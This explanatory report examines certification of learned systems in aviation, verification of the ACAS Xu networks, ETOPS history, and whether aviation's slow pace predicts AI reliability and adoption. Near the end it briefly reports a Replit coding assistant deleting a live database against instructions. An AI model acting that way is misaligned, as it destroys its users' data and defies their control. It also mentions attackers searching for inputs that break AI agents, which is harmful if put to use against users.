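EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The paper adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and discusses operations with nobody present to supervise the system. It is still proposed guidance, and EASA calls it a "vector of exploration".

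### The joint standard

Manufacturers want a standard that both agencies accept, as both already accept DO-178C. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft follows the W-shaped process and sets requirements for the data, the training and the conversion of the trained model to run on aircraft hardware.

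The standard's first version will cover only networks that learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before installation, in functions up to Level C. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments on a ballot that ended in April 2025 and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with reports on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

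EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the finished network. It wants developers to state and measure properties such as the expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much small changes in the input change the output. The FAA has a point, because a well-run process is weaker evidence about a network than about a conventional program, which people can inspect. But the finished network's measured error depends on whether the test data resemble real flying, and regulators can learn how developers chose those data only by examining the process.

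If the FAA's estimate of three to five years is right, methods for highly critical systems will arrive between August 2027 and August 2029. The early end of that range looks unlikely, because in September 2025 the committee had not agreed even on initial guidance for Levels A and B, and it has since missed its date for the easier levels.

### Compressing ACAS Xu into neural networks

The most closely studied learned system in aviation has an unusual advantage because engineers already know the right answers. ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for large drones, also looks up its advice in a table. One version of its table for turning manoeuvres took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues at Stanford trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, penalising errors more heavily if they would change the advice.

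The researchers later used 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Each has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,300 adjustable numbers. Together, the 45 networks have about 600,000 adjustable numbers, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

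Simulations suggested that the networks performed about as well as the table, but simulations can only sample the possible encounters. In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that can prove that a statement about a network holds for every input in a given range. It relies on the simple form of each neuron, which adds up its inputs and then outputs the sum or zero, whichever is larger.

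For example, a single neuron might output the larger of 0 and 2*x* − 1, where *x* is from 0 to 1. Proving that the output never exceeds 1 requires checking only two cases. If *x* is below 0.5, the output is 0. Otherwise it is 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, but 300 neurons with two cases each give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids most of this work by putting off the split into cases until it can't make progress without one.

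The team tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "no turn" never gets the best score | 42 | Proved for all |
| If it is close and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "no turn" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
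| In the same situation, "no turn" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the vertical gap is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |

When a property fails, Reluplex gives engineers an input that breaks it, which is as useful as a proof. However, even a full set of proofs would not have shown that aircraft using the networks stay apart. Each proof covered one network's advice at one moment, within a chosen range of inputs, rather than a whole encounter, in which the system switches between networks while both aircraft move. Reluplex also rounded numbers in its own calculations, and Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later showed that rounding errors can make such proofs wrong.

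Researchers have since closed some of these gaps. In 2018 a program called ReluVal took about four hours to settle a question that Reluplex had failed to settle in more than five days. In international competitions, the best programs now settle nearly all of 186 standard questions about these networks within a limit of about two minutes each. In 2019 Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer combined such proofs with limits on how the aircraft can move. They proved that networks for simplified systems based on ACAS X would prevent collisions throughout an encounter, although the guarantee could fail if the other aircraft manoeuvred more sharply than they had assumed. In 2021 a French team proposed keeping parts of the original table on board as a backup for situations in which nobody could prove the networks safe.

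This approach is much harder to use for cameras. An engineer can write "close and approaching from the left" as a range for each of five numbers. A one-megapixel colour image has three million numbers, and nobody knows how to write "contains a runway" as limits on them.

### Learned systems in flight and on test

Most current projects either give advice or fly under a test pilot's supervision. Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues in Germany and at NASA developed a neural network that reads runway signs from a camera to help pilots track their position on the ground. They first designed it for Level D, and in 2023 they described a Level C version in which two different networks check each other. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution, since both networks may misread the same faded or snow-covered sign. The project was a case study for certification methods, not a product.

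Vision-based landing is more ambitious, because an error near the ground could be catastrophic. The FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean flight-tested a landing guidance system that uses neural networks, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. Airbus went further with an A350 test aircraft, which taxied, took off and landed using cameras and image recognition. The project had made more than 500 flights when it ended in 2020, but about 450 of them only collected video. Six flights tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each. Those 30 landings show that the idea works, but an airline version that steered to touchdown in fog would normally need Level A, which is beyond both EASA's starting limit and the first version of ED-324.

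The US Air Force has given learned systems the most control. Its X-62A is an F-16 with computers that can imitate other aircraft, and in December 2022 learned programs began flying it. In September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The defence research agency DARPA reported 21 test flights and said engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between them. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the programs off, though they didn't need to during the dogfights. The aircraft is experimental, so its software didn't have to meet a civil design assurance level, whereas an airline couldn't change its flight software this way between flights.

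Civil developers tend to use learning sparingly. Durand said that Joby's automated flying system uses it for only three functions: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Conventional software does the rest. He would like to be able to update trained models periodically without full recertification, but said that regulators and the industry still have to work out how. Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in EASA's 2026 competition for AI projects, offers a cockpit assistant that compares options and leaves the decision to the pilot.

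Some companies avoid learned components. Reliable Robotics, which is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aircraft, has left machine learning out of its flight system and is seeking approval under existing rules. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) observes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write down the facts and rules.

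## Why aviation's progress took decades

About thirty years passed between the first complete automatic landing system and the last stage of approval for landing in fog. European regulators set the end of 2015 as the deadline for correcting the TCAS fault behind the 2002 Überlingen collision. Only part of these years went into making equipment reliable or showing that it was. Much of the rest went into refitting old aircraft, upgrading airports and getting countries to agree.

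### Where the time went

Some of the delay came from sensors, computers and engines that weren't good enough yet. In 1945 the radio beam caused about half the scatter in automatic approaches. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X uses a mathematical method from the 1950s, but its 300-megabyte table wasn't practical until memory became cheap. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a history of twin-engine flights over oceans, reports that the FAA required jet engine overhauls every 1,000 hours in 1958 but only every 8,000 by 1968.

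Only part of the time spent on approval goes to checking reliability. Regulators need time to examine tests and failure analyses, but they also spend years on procedure. The FAA's rule on hidden failures, for example, took effect fourteen years after an advisory group recommended it. The time spent waiting for rare failures goes entirely to checking reliability, because some faults appear only after millions of hours of operation.

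The other causes have little to do with the equipment's reliability. A perfect autopilot still can't land in fog at an airport whose radio beam and lighting aren't up to standard. Many airlines also had little use for such landings, and BOAC's successor removed the automatic landing system from its VC10s partly for that reason. Weisberger's *Category III landings come to bizav* reports that landings in very low visibility reached business jets more than three decades after they became possible, because approval had until then required an automatic landing system.

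International disagreement delayed twin-engine flights over oceans. Many countries read ICAO's guidance as letting twin-engine aircraft fly up to 90 minutes from an airport at normal speed, about the distance they cover in 120 minutes on one engine. From 1976, airlines in some of those countries flew the twin-engine Airbus A300 across the North Atlantic. American airlines did not get a comparable limit until 1985, so aircraft reliability can't explain the whole nine-year delay.

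Airliners also stay in service for decades. If each one lasts 25 years and the fleet stays the same size, equipment fitted only to new aircraft will be on 20% of the fleet after five years. When two aircraft meet, there is then a 4% chance that both have it.

### From the first event to a fitted fleet

Each case in the table starts with an accident or incident that drew attention to the problem. Where regulators required the equipment, the "fleet fitted" column generally gives the deadline.

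| Change | First event | Fix agreed or ordered | Fleet fitted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground-proximity warning, US airlines | Eastern 401, December 1972 | After TWA 514, December 1974 | 1975 | About 3 years |
| Terrain warning with a stored map, US airlines | Cali, December 1995 | 2000 | March 2005 | 9 years |
| TCAS version 7.1, Europe | Near collision in Japan, January 2001 | June 2008 | December 2015 | 15 years |
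| A330 airspeed probes | Air France 447, June 2009 | August 2009 | January 2010 | 7 months |
| MCAS redesign | Lion Air 610, October 2018 | November 2020 | Before each aircraft returned to service | At least 2 years |
| A320 elevator software | JetBlue, 30 October 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 1 December 2025, except for fewer than 100 aircraft | 32 days |

These starting dates make some of the responses look quicker than they were. Aircraft had been flying into mountains long before 1972, and regulators and airlines knew about probe icing before the Air France crash. The MCAS row makes the response look slower than it was, because the grounding in March 2019 took the old software out of passenger service long before the new version was ready.

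Simulations had predicted the TCAS fault early in 2000, according to Chabert and Drévillon (2008) in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1*. They estimated that this fault and pilots' misreading of one instruction would together cause a collision over Europe every three years, more than 25 times the tolerable rate. They compared fifteen timetables for introducing version 7.1, and only one finished the work before the next collision was expected. Fitting it only to new aircraft would have brought no short-term benefit.

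The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) called the old version of the collision-avoidance software an unacceptable safety risk, but gave airlines four more years to replace it so that the industry would have a "realistic time" to adapt. No airliners collided over Europe in the decade after Überlingen. If the estimated collision risk had been right, the chance of that was only about 4%, so the estimate was probably too high, though regulators didn't know this when they set the deadline.

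### Why some software took days

New hardware takes years to introduce because somebody has to design it, make thousands of units, get the installation approved for each aircraft type and take every aircraft out of service to fit it. Airlines prefer to fit it during scheduled maintenance. They installed ground-proximity warning systems faster than most hardware, and replacing the A330's probes took only months because the new ones already existed.

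The A320 correction was quick mainly because airlines went back to earlier software that regulators had already approved. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, at $255 in labour each. The agency also skipped the usual public comment period, because the fault could have led to the loss of an aircraft.

Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 1,000 older aircraft also needed different hardware, which would take longer. Fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting three days after the order, so either that count was too high or airlines swapped the hardware faster than expected. EASA didn't allow newer software without the fault until eight months after the recall.

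Changing how software works can take as long as changing hardware. The MCAS redesign and its review took two years. TCAS version 7.1 was also largely a software change, but it had to work between aircraft with equipment from different manufacturers, so the industry needed a common standard first.

Airlines can also be slow to install available software. Ostrower (October 2026) reported in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that bugs had led U.S. airlines to avoid updating the aircraft's flight-management software. An airline that waits keeps the old software's faults, but it already knows about them.

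### Twin-engine flights far from airports

ETOPS, the rules for flying twin-engine airliners far from an airport, first required long service experience and later let manufacturers replace much of it with tests. In 1953 American regulators barred airliners with two or three engines from going more than 60 minutes, at their speed with one engine out, from a suitable airport. Piston engines of the time failed about once in 4,000 hours. If *r* is the failure rate of each engine and *T* is the length of the diversion in hours, the rate at which a twin loses one engine and then the other before landing is about:

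2 × *r*² × *T*

The formula includes a 2 because either engine may fail first. The table applies the formula to the limits that regulators set later. SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations* gives the figure in the last row, which is the stricter limit for diversions longer than three hours.

| Stage | Engine failures or shutdowns | Longest diversion | Loss of both engines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
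| 1953, piston engines | 1 in 4,000 hours | 1 hour | 1 in 8 million flight hours |
| 1985 | 1 in 20,000 hours | 2 hours | 1 in 100 million |
| 1988 | 1 in 50,000 hours | 3 hours | 1 in 420 million |
| Beyond three hours | 1 in 100,000 hours | 4 hours, for example | 1 in 1.25 billion |

So the calculated risk fell even as the diversions got longer. The formula overstates the risk by treating every flight as if it were always at its farthest point from an airport, but it also assumes that the engines fail independently, which understates the risk.

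In the 1960s the FAA exempted three-engine jets from the 60-minute rule. Few airlines needed the same exemption for twin-engine jets until the late 1970s, when manufacturers began building ones with enough range to use it. DeSantis puts the cost of a flight from St Louis to Paris at $56,000 for a 370-seat Boeing 747 and $30,000 for a 190-seat twin-engine 767. The cost per seat is about the same, but the smaller aircraft let an airline make money on a route that couldn't fill a 747.

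Boeing asked for a longer limit in 1980. The FAA's head, Lynn Helms, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. Helms worried less about the engines than about whether one engine could keep the aircraft flying and also power its electrics, hydraulics and de-icing. Boeing added better fire suppression in the cargo hold and another source of electricity, which reportedly changed his mind.

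Two 767s lost power in both engines in the summer of 1983. An Air Canada crew ran out of fuel after a unit conversion mistake and glided to a disused air base. A month later, a United crew shut down both engines because they were overheating, then restarted them. In each case, one cause affected both engines. Dick Taylor of Boeing argued that running out of fuel stops any number of engines, and that a third or fourth engine helps only when two fail for separate reasons.

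In June 1985 the FAA began allowing approved twin-engine airliners to fly routes up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed. Approval normally required the engine type to have accumulated 250,000 hours of service on that aircraft type, and the airline to have a year's experience with that combination of aircraft and engine. One of the 767's two engine types had passed 250,000 hours by mid-1984, about two years after the aircraft entered service. In December 1988 the FAA raised the limit to 180 minutes for airlines that had operated at 120 minutes for a year.

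An engine type at the 1985 limit would have 12 or 13 shutdowns in 250,000 hours, enough for a fair estimate of the rate. Showing directly that aircraft lose both engines no more than once in 100 million hours would have taken 300 million flight hours without such a loss. Regulators could therefore measure single failures during the wait, but they still had to calculate the risk of losing both engines.

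### What replaced the wait for the 777

Under those rules the twin-engine Boeing 777 would have needed about two years in service to qualify for 180 minutes, while airlines could fly the four-engine Airbus A340 across the Pacific as soon as they received it. Boeing asked for 180 minutes from the first day. The FAA agreed in 1994, on five conditions:

- Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns, where older rules required only that a shutdown be safe.
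- The design had to deal with the causes of past shutdowns and diversions on other aircraft.
- Tests had to confirm that those solutions worked.
- Failure rates during testing had to match those of aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
- Boeing had to track every relevant problem and have a proven remedy in the design before approval.

An engine went through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and an aircraft had to complete 1,000 flight cycles. The 777 also flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine. A 1987 MIT study for the FAA had criticised the agency for not requiring such flights, since a crew might then fly the procedure for the first time with passengers on board. According to DeSantis, FAA staff spent 120,000 hours on the 777, about three times as much as on any other aircraft. The ETOPS work added nine months to certification but replaced about two years of restricted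 service.

Pilots and passenger groups were sceptical. Richard Livingston of the Airline Passengers Association of North America, a former FAA official, said that no amount of testing could replace daily use. Gary Wagner, an Air Canada pilot, asked why anyone would take an aircraft to its limits while "the paint is still wet". Airbus feared that a few frightening diversions would turn the public against ETOPS, though it was also selling the A340, a four-engine aircraft that didn't need ETOPS approval.

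The Airbus A320 helped to persuade the FAA. Its engines had only two shutdowns in the first two years. After four months, their shutdown rate was seven times the 180-minute limit, but it looked high because the fleet had flown so few hours. The FAA concluded that the engines had been reliable from the start.

The 777 was approved in May 1995. United, the first airline to fly it, kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to satisfy its pilots' union. European regulators also began with 120 minutes. DeSantis says the regulators required 20,000 hours of service before allowing 180, or 50,000 for General Electric's all-new engine, while Smithsonian Magazine says the restriction lasted a year. Even the 50,000 hours was a fifth of the original American requirement.

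The critics were partly right. In 2003 the FAA reported that Boeing 777 engines had shut down in service because of conditions that inspectors had seen in parts from the 3,000-flight tests and classed as minor. It concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early failure modes, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Instead of bringing back the waiting period, the FAA required complete teardowns of test engines and analysis of anything abnormal.

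DeSantis wrote in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger ETOPS was meant to address. DeSantis excludes a British Airways 777 because it was landing when ice in its fuel system starved both engines. It crashed just short of the runway at Heathrow in January 2008, and nobody died. The 777 model had by then been in service for more than twelve years, so two years of restricted flying at the start would probably not have revealed the problem.

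### How much of the time was exposure

Exposure, meaning the flights and hours in which failures could appear, seems to account for between a tenth and a third of the time in these cases. This estimate is rough because engineers kept improving the equipment while the hours accumulated. For ETOPS, service requirements took up perhaps five of the fifteen years between Boeing's first request and the 777's approval. Air Inter received permission to land in fog about twenty months after regulators approved its aircraft, though BEA spent longer collecting evidence. For TCAS version 7.1, simulation had found the main fault before the fifteen-year period began, so almost none of that time was necessary exposure.

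These figures cover only the time before regulators allowed a change. Rarer faults, such as those behind the Malaysia Airlines and Qantas upsets, appeared only in later service, and finding them depends more on hours flown than on years in service. The A330 and A340 took about fifteen years to fly the 28 million hours that included the Qantas upset. The world's airliners now fly that many hours in less than four months.

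## Whether aviation's pace predicts the pace of AI

A popular AI service can build up operating experience even faster than the world's airliners do. If reliability depends on how much people use a system, AI may not need decades to become dependable in work where mistakes can kill. But people would first have to let an unproven system do that work on a large scale. The best-known argument for slow progress is that people mostly won't allow this, and shouldn't.

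### The case for slow progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, even if AI methods improve very quickly. They think safety limits how fast AI can spread in highly consequential work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions, which gives its developers better data for improving it further. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much the driving could expand in each round. They see the same "capability-reliability gap", the distance between what a system can sometimes do and what it does dependably,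 in many other uses of AI.

The time this takes depends on how long each round lasts and how much use can grow from one round to the next. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 uses per round and wants to reach 300 million. Doubling each time takes about 18 rounds, and growing tenfold takes six. That is 18 years or six years if a round lasts a year, and 18 months or six months if it lasts a month. Aviation's rounds often lasted years, partly because refitting aircraft and getting countries to agree took time.

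Critics doubt that safety concerns limit people's use of AI as much as the essay suggests. Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals already use AI in consequential work without waiting for their institutions' approval. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. They cite an August 2024 survey, now more than two years old, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

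Will Hunt studied aviation in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a report for the University of California, Berkeley. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes the report as a case study of a measured approach, in which companies apply AI to non-critical functions first. A commentary in Breaking Defense recommends aircraft testing as a model for AI, though it notes that developers can correct software much faster than a flawed physical prototype.

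Narayanan and Kapoor later made the link to aviation themselves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which they wrote with colleagues at Princeton (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used standards from aviation, nuclear power and cars to decide what to measure in AI agents. A policy report from the New Lines Institute (2026) goes further, arguing that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work will continue to sharply limit the technology's effect on productivity.

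### How long the evidence takes to gather

The rule of three gives a rough waiting time. If *p* is the highest acceptable failure rate per use, then:

years needed = 3 ÷ (*p* × uses per year)

This assumes that no failure occurs, that uses are independent and that future uses resemble past ones. The table applies it to three systems. For landings, the table assumes that 1% of the world's airline flights end in an automatic landing. The robotaxi rows use 208 million miles a year, because Waymo, the American robotaxi company, says it drives more than 4 million miles a week. The medical AI is hypothetical and is assumed to issue a million prescriptions a year.

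| System and failure | Acceptable rate | Failure-free uses needed | Time needed | Lowest rate a version can show in three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic landing, fatal accident | 1 in 10 million landings | 30 million | 78 years | 1 in 32,000 |
| Robotaxi, serious injury | 1 in 4.8 million miles | 14 million | 25 days | 1 in 17 million |
| Robotaxi, fatal crash | 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million | 17 months | 1 in 17 million |
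| Medical AI, seriously harmful error | 1 in 100,000 prescriptions | 300,000 | Under 4 months | 1 in 83,000 |

The time needed to demonstrate reliability depends at least as much on the acceptable failure rate as on the number of uses. The robotaxi rates are roughly those of human drivers. If the medical AI had to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion limit for each prescription, demonstrating that it did would take 3,000 years.

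In the last column, the count restarts whenever the developer releases a new version. A company that released new robotaxi software every three months could never show that any one version met the target for fatal crashes, however many years the company operated. The medical AI would miss its target too, but only narrowly.

Starting from zero each time is too strict, because a new version usually has a lot in common with the old one. With a conventional program, engineers can at least see which lines changed. Retraining a neural network can change any of its weights, so it is harder to say how much of the old record still applies.

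### Why AI could be faster

One AI model can serve millions of people at once, while every extra flight needs an aircraft and a crew. But all that use is informative only if somebody notices the failures, which can be harder to notice than a plane crash. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis, made by the medical software company Epic, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting what doctors already suspected.

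Developers can also correct software quickly, as airlines did with the A320 in 2025. However, an update had introduced that fault. A company that can release corrections every week can introduce new faults just as often, and the previous version's record is then weaker evidence that the current version is reliable.

Simulation can replace some real use, as it did for TCAS and ACAS X, but it covers only the situations that engineers think to include. Simulating a sick patient or an angry customer is harder than simulating two aircraft.

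Most tasks don't need anything like an airliner's reliability. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes only 3,000 uses without a failure. This is a good reason to expect fast adoption in ordinary office work, but it is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is about consequential tasks. People may also stop checking an assistant that is usually right, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

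The hardest advantage to judge is AI's ability to help verify other AI. Models can write tests and search for inputs that cause failures, and they don't get tired. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If this improvement continues, verification could become much faster. But a model may share blind spots with the model it checks, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did with each other.

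### Why AI could be slower

An airliner's designers know the speeds, heights and weights at which it will fly, whereas a general assistant has to deal with whatever people type. In the Princeton tests, many models coped well when a tool failed but did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Developers can narrow the task, for example to driving in a few cities. That works, but success in one narrow task is then weaker evidence of how well AI will do in the next.

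Attackers are a bigger problem for the exposure model, because they don't choose inputs at random. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, an attacker can look for it and use it repeatedly. Aviation's failure calculations also leave out sabotage, which airports deal with through screening and guards. A company can similarly restrict who can reach an AI system and what the system may do, but this is difficult for an agent that must read e-mail from strangers.

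A fault in a widely used model can also affect every user at once. Airliners have the same weakness, as the A320 recall showed. But the same correction works for every user, and the first failure can warn the others. That helps when failures are spread over months, but much less if something common to all users, such as a change in a medical guideline, triggers the fault everywhere on the same day.

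Frequent new versions may be the most serious difference, because they reduce the advantage of having so many uses. Customers with critical work could keep one frozen version for years, as the FAA's preference for learned systems implies, but they would miss any improvements in newer versions, including in safety. Or they could trust the process that approves each version, and robotaxis are the best test of that so far.

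### What robotaxis show

Google began its self-driving project, which became Waymo, in 2009. About fourteen years later, Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo's safety page, so it had doubled about every five months. The company took much longer to make the cars good enough to drive alone than to accumulate experience afterwards.

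Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

The result is strong even with only three crashes. The 95% interval for the expected count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure.

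This is the company's own analysis, though it uses federally required crash reports and publishes the data for others to check. The human figures include drunk and tired drivers, and leave out freeways. Waymo's cities also get hardly any snow. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published its own count in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It identified 64 crashes that were probably serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

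In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They estimated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, most of it in the last two years. But it used many software versions over those miles, so they don't show that the current version meets the target.

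Waymo approves a release on the basis of a safety case rather than a count of miles driven. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system is safe enough. The crash record then provides a check on whether this process approves good versions. Aviation regulators do something similar when they rely on the record of earlier airliners. The two industries also share an investigator, the NTSB. The Verge Today (2026) reports that the agency is investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to 6, and the child reported minor injuries.

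Robotaxis also have an easier target than airliners, because human drivers crash so often. At an average of 20 miles an hour, three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one per 4.5 million hours, more than 200 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since many of the crashes may have been another driver's fault. But a robotaxi can evidently be much safer than a human driver without coming close to aviation's limit.

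### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is letting an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

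This is a lot like the staged approval of automatic landing, but the stages are far shorter. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would show that it is probably below 0.6%. Those rates would be far too high for a flight-control computer, but they are easier to accept for acne cream because the short list limits how much harm a mistake can do. For the same reason, the FAA wants to introduce learned systems first in functions where a failure would have minor effects.

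The pilot scheme would be a poor model for riskier drugs. If a dangerous reaction occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have it. Physicians who review prescriptions also see what the AI chose but may not learn what happened to the patient afterwards. A similar scheme for heart medicines would need far more patients and a way to follow them up.

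### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's measurements are probably the most widely quoted evidence that AI is improving quickly. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agents' success rate against how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an agent will succeed half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

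An airline could not use a system that works only half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter, but not 99% horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these would require many more tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend.

A simple version of the curve shows how much the success rate matters. Suppose the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The fitted curve then has a convenient form:

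chance of success ÷ chance of failure = 50% horizon ÷ task length

| Required success rate | Longest task, if the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.6 minutes |
| 99.9999% | 0.1 seconds |

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. On this curve, the failure rate for tasks of any fixed length would fall about tenfold each year. An agent that now completes a one-hour task about 96% of the time would reach one failure in a billion in seven or eight years, a much faster pace than aviation's.

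I̶t would be a mistake to rely on this extrapolation, because nobody has measured the far end of the curve.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Within that range, giving an agent a shorter task would barely make it more reliable.

Failures also tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of succeeding, ten attempts and a perfect checker would produce a success 99.9% of the time. With results like GPT-5's, about a third of the tasks would still fail.

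Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents its researchers use perform unevenly. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with an estimate based on METR's chart. For September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours at 80% success, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. The estimate looks too high, because METR's own figure two months later was 27 hours at only 50% success. An estimate of 6 hours 45 minutes would still leave a gap of about 34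 times for OpenAI and 45 times for Google.

Rabanser and colleagues tested reliability more directly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They also reworded the instructions and deliberately made tools fail. Over those 24 months, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only a little. Their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, and they broke fewer rules, but their results still varied from run to run.

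However, this score differs from reliability in aviation because the researchers designed it to be independent of accuracy. For consistency, a task with success rate *p* scores (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that fails every time scores 1, the maximum. An engineer counting failures per flight would prefer the first agent. The study is good evidence that AI agents remain unpredictable, but it doesn't show that they fail nearly as often as they did two years earlier.

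### Adoption, reliability and policy

Someone who says AI must take as long as aviation did could be predicting how fast people will adopt AI, estimating how fast engineers can make it reliable, or recommending how fast regulators should allow it. The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

The comparison with aviation fails to predict how most AI is adopted. An airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, but a company can usually release a chatbot or a coding agent without a certificate. People then use it whether or not it is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The comparison predicts adoption much better where a regulator controls access, as with medical devices and aircraft. Even in medicine, though,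 a doctor can ask a general chatbot that no regulator has approved for medical use.

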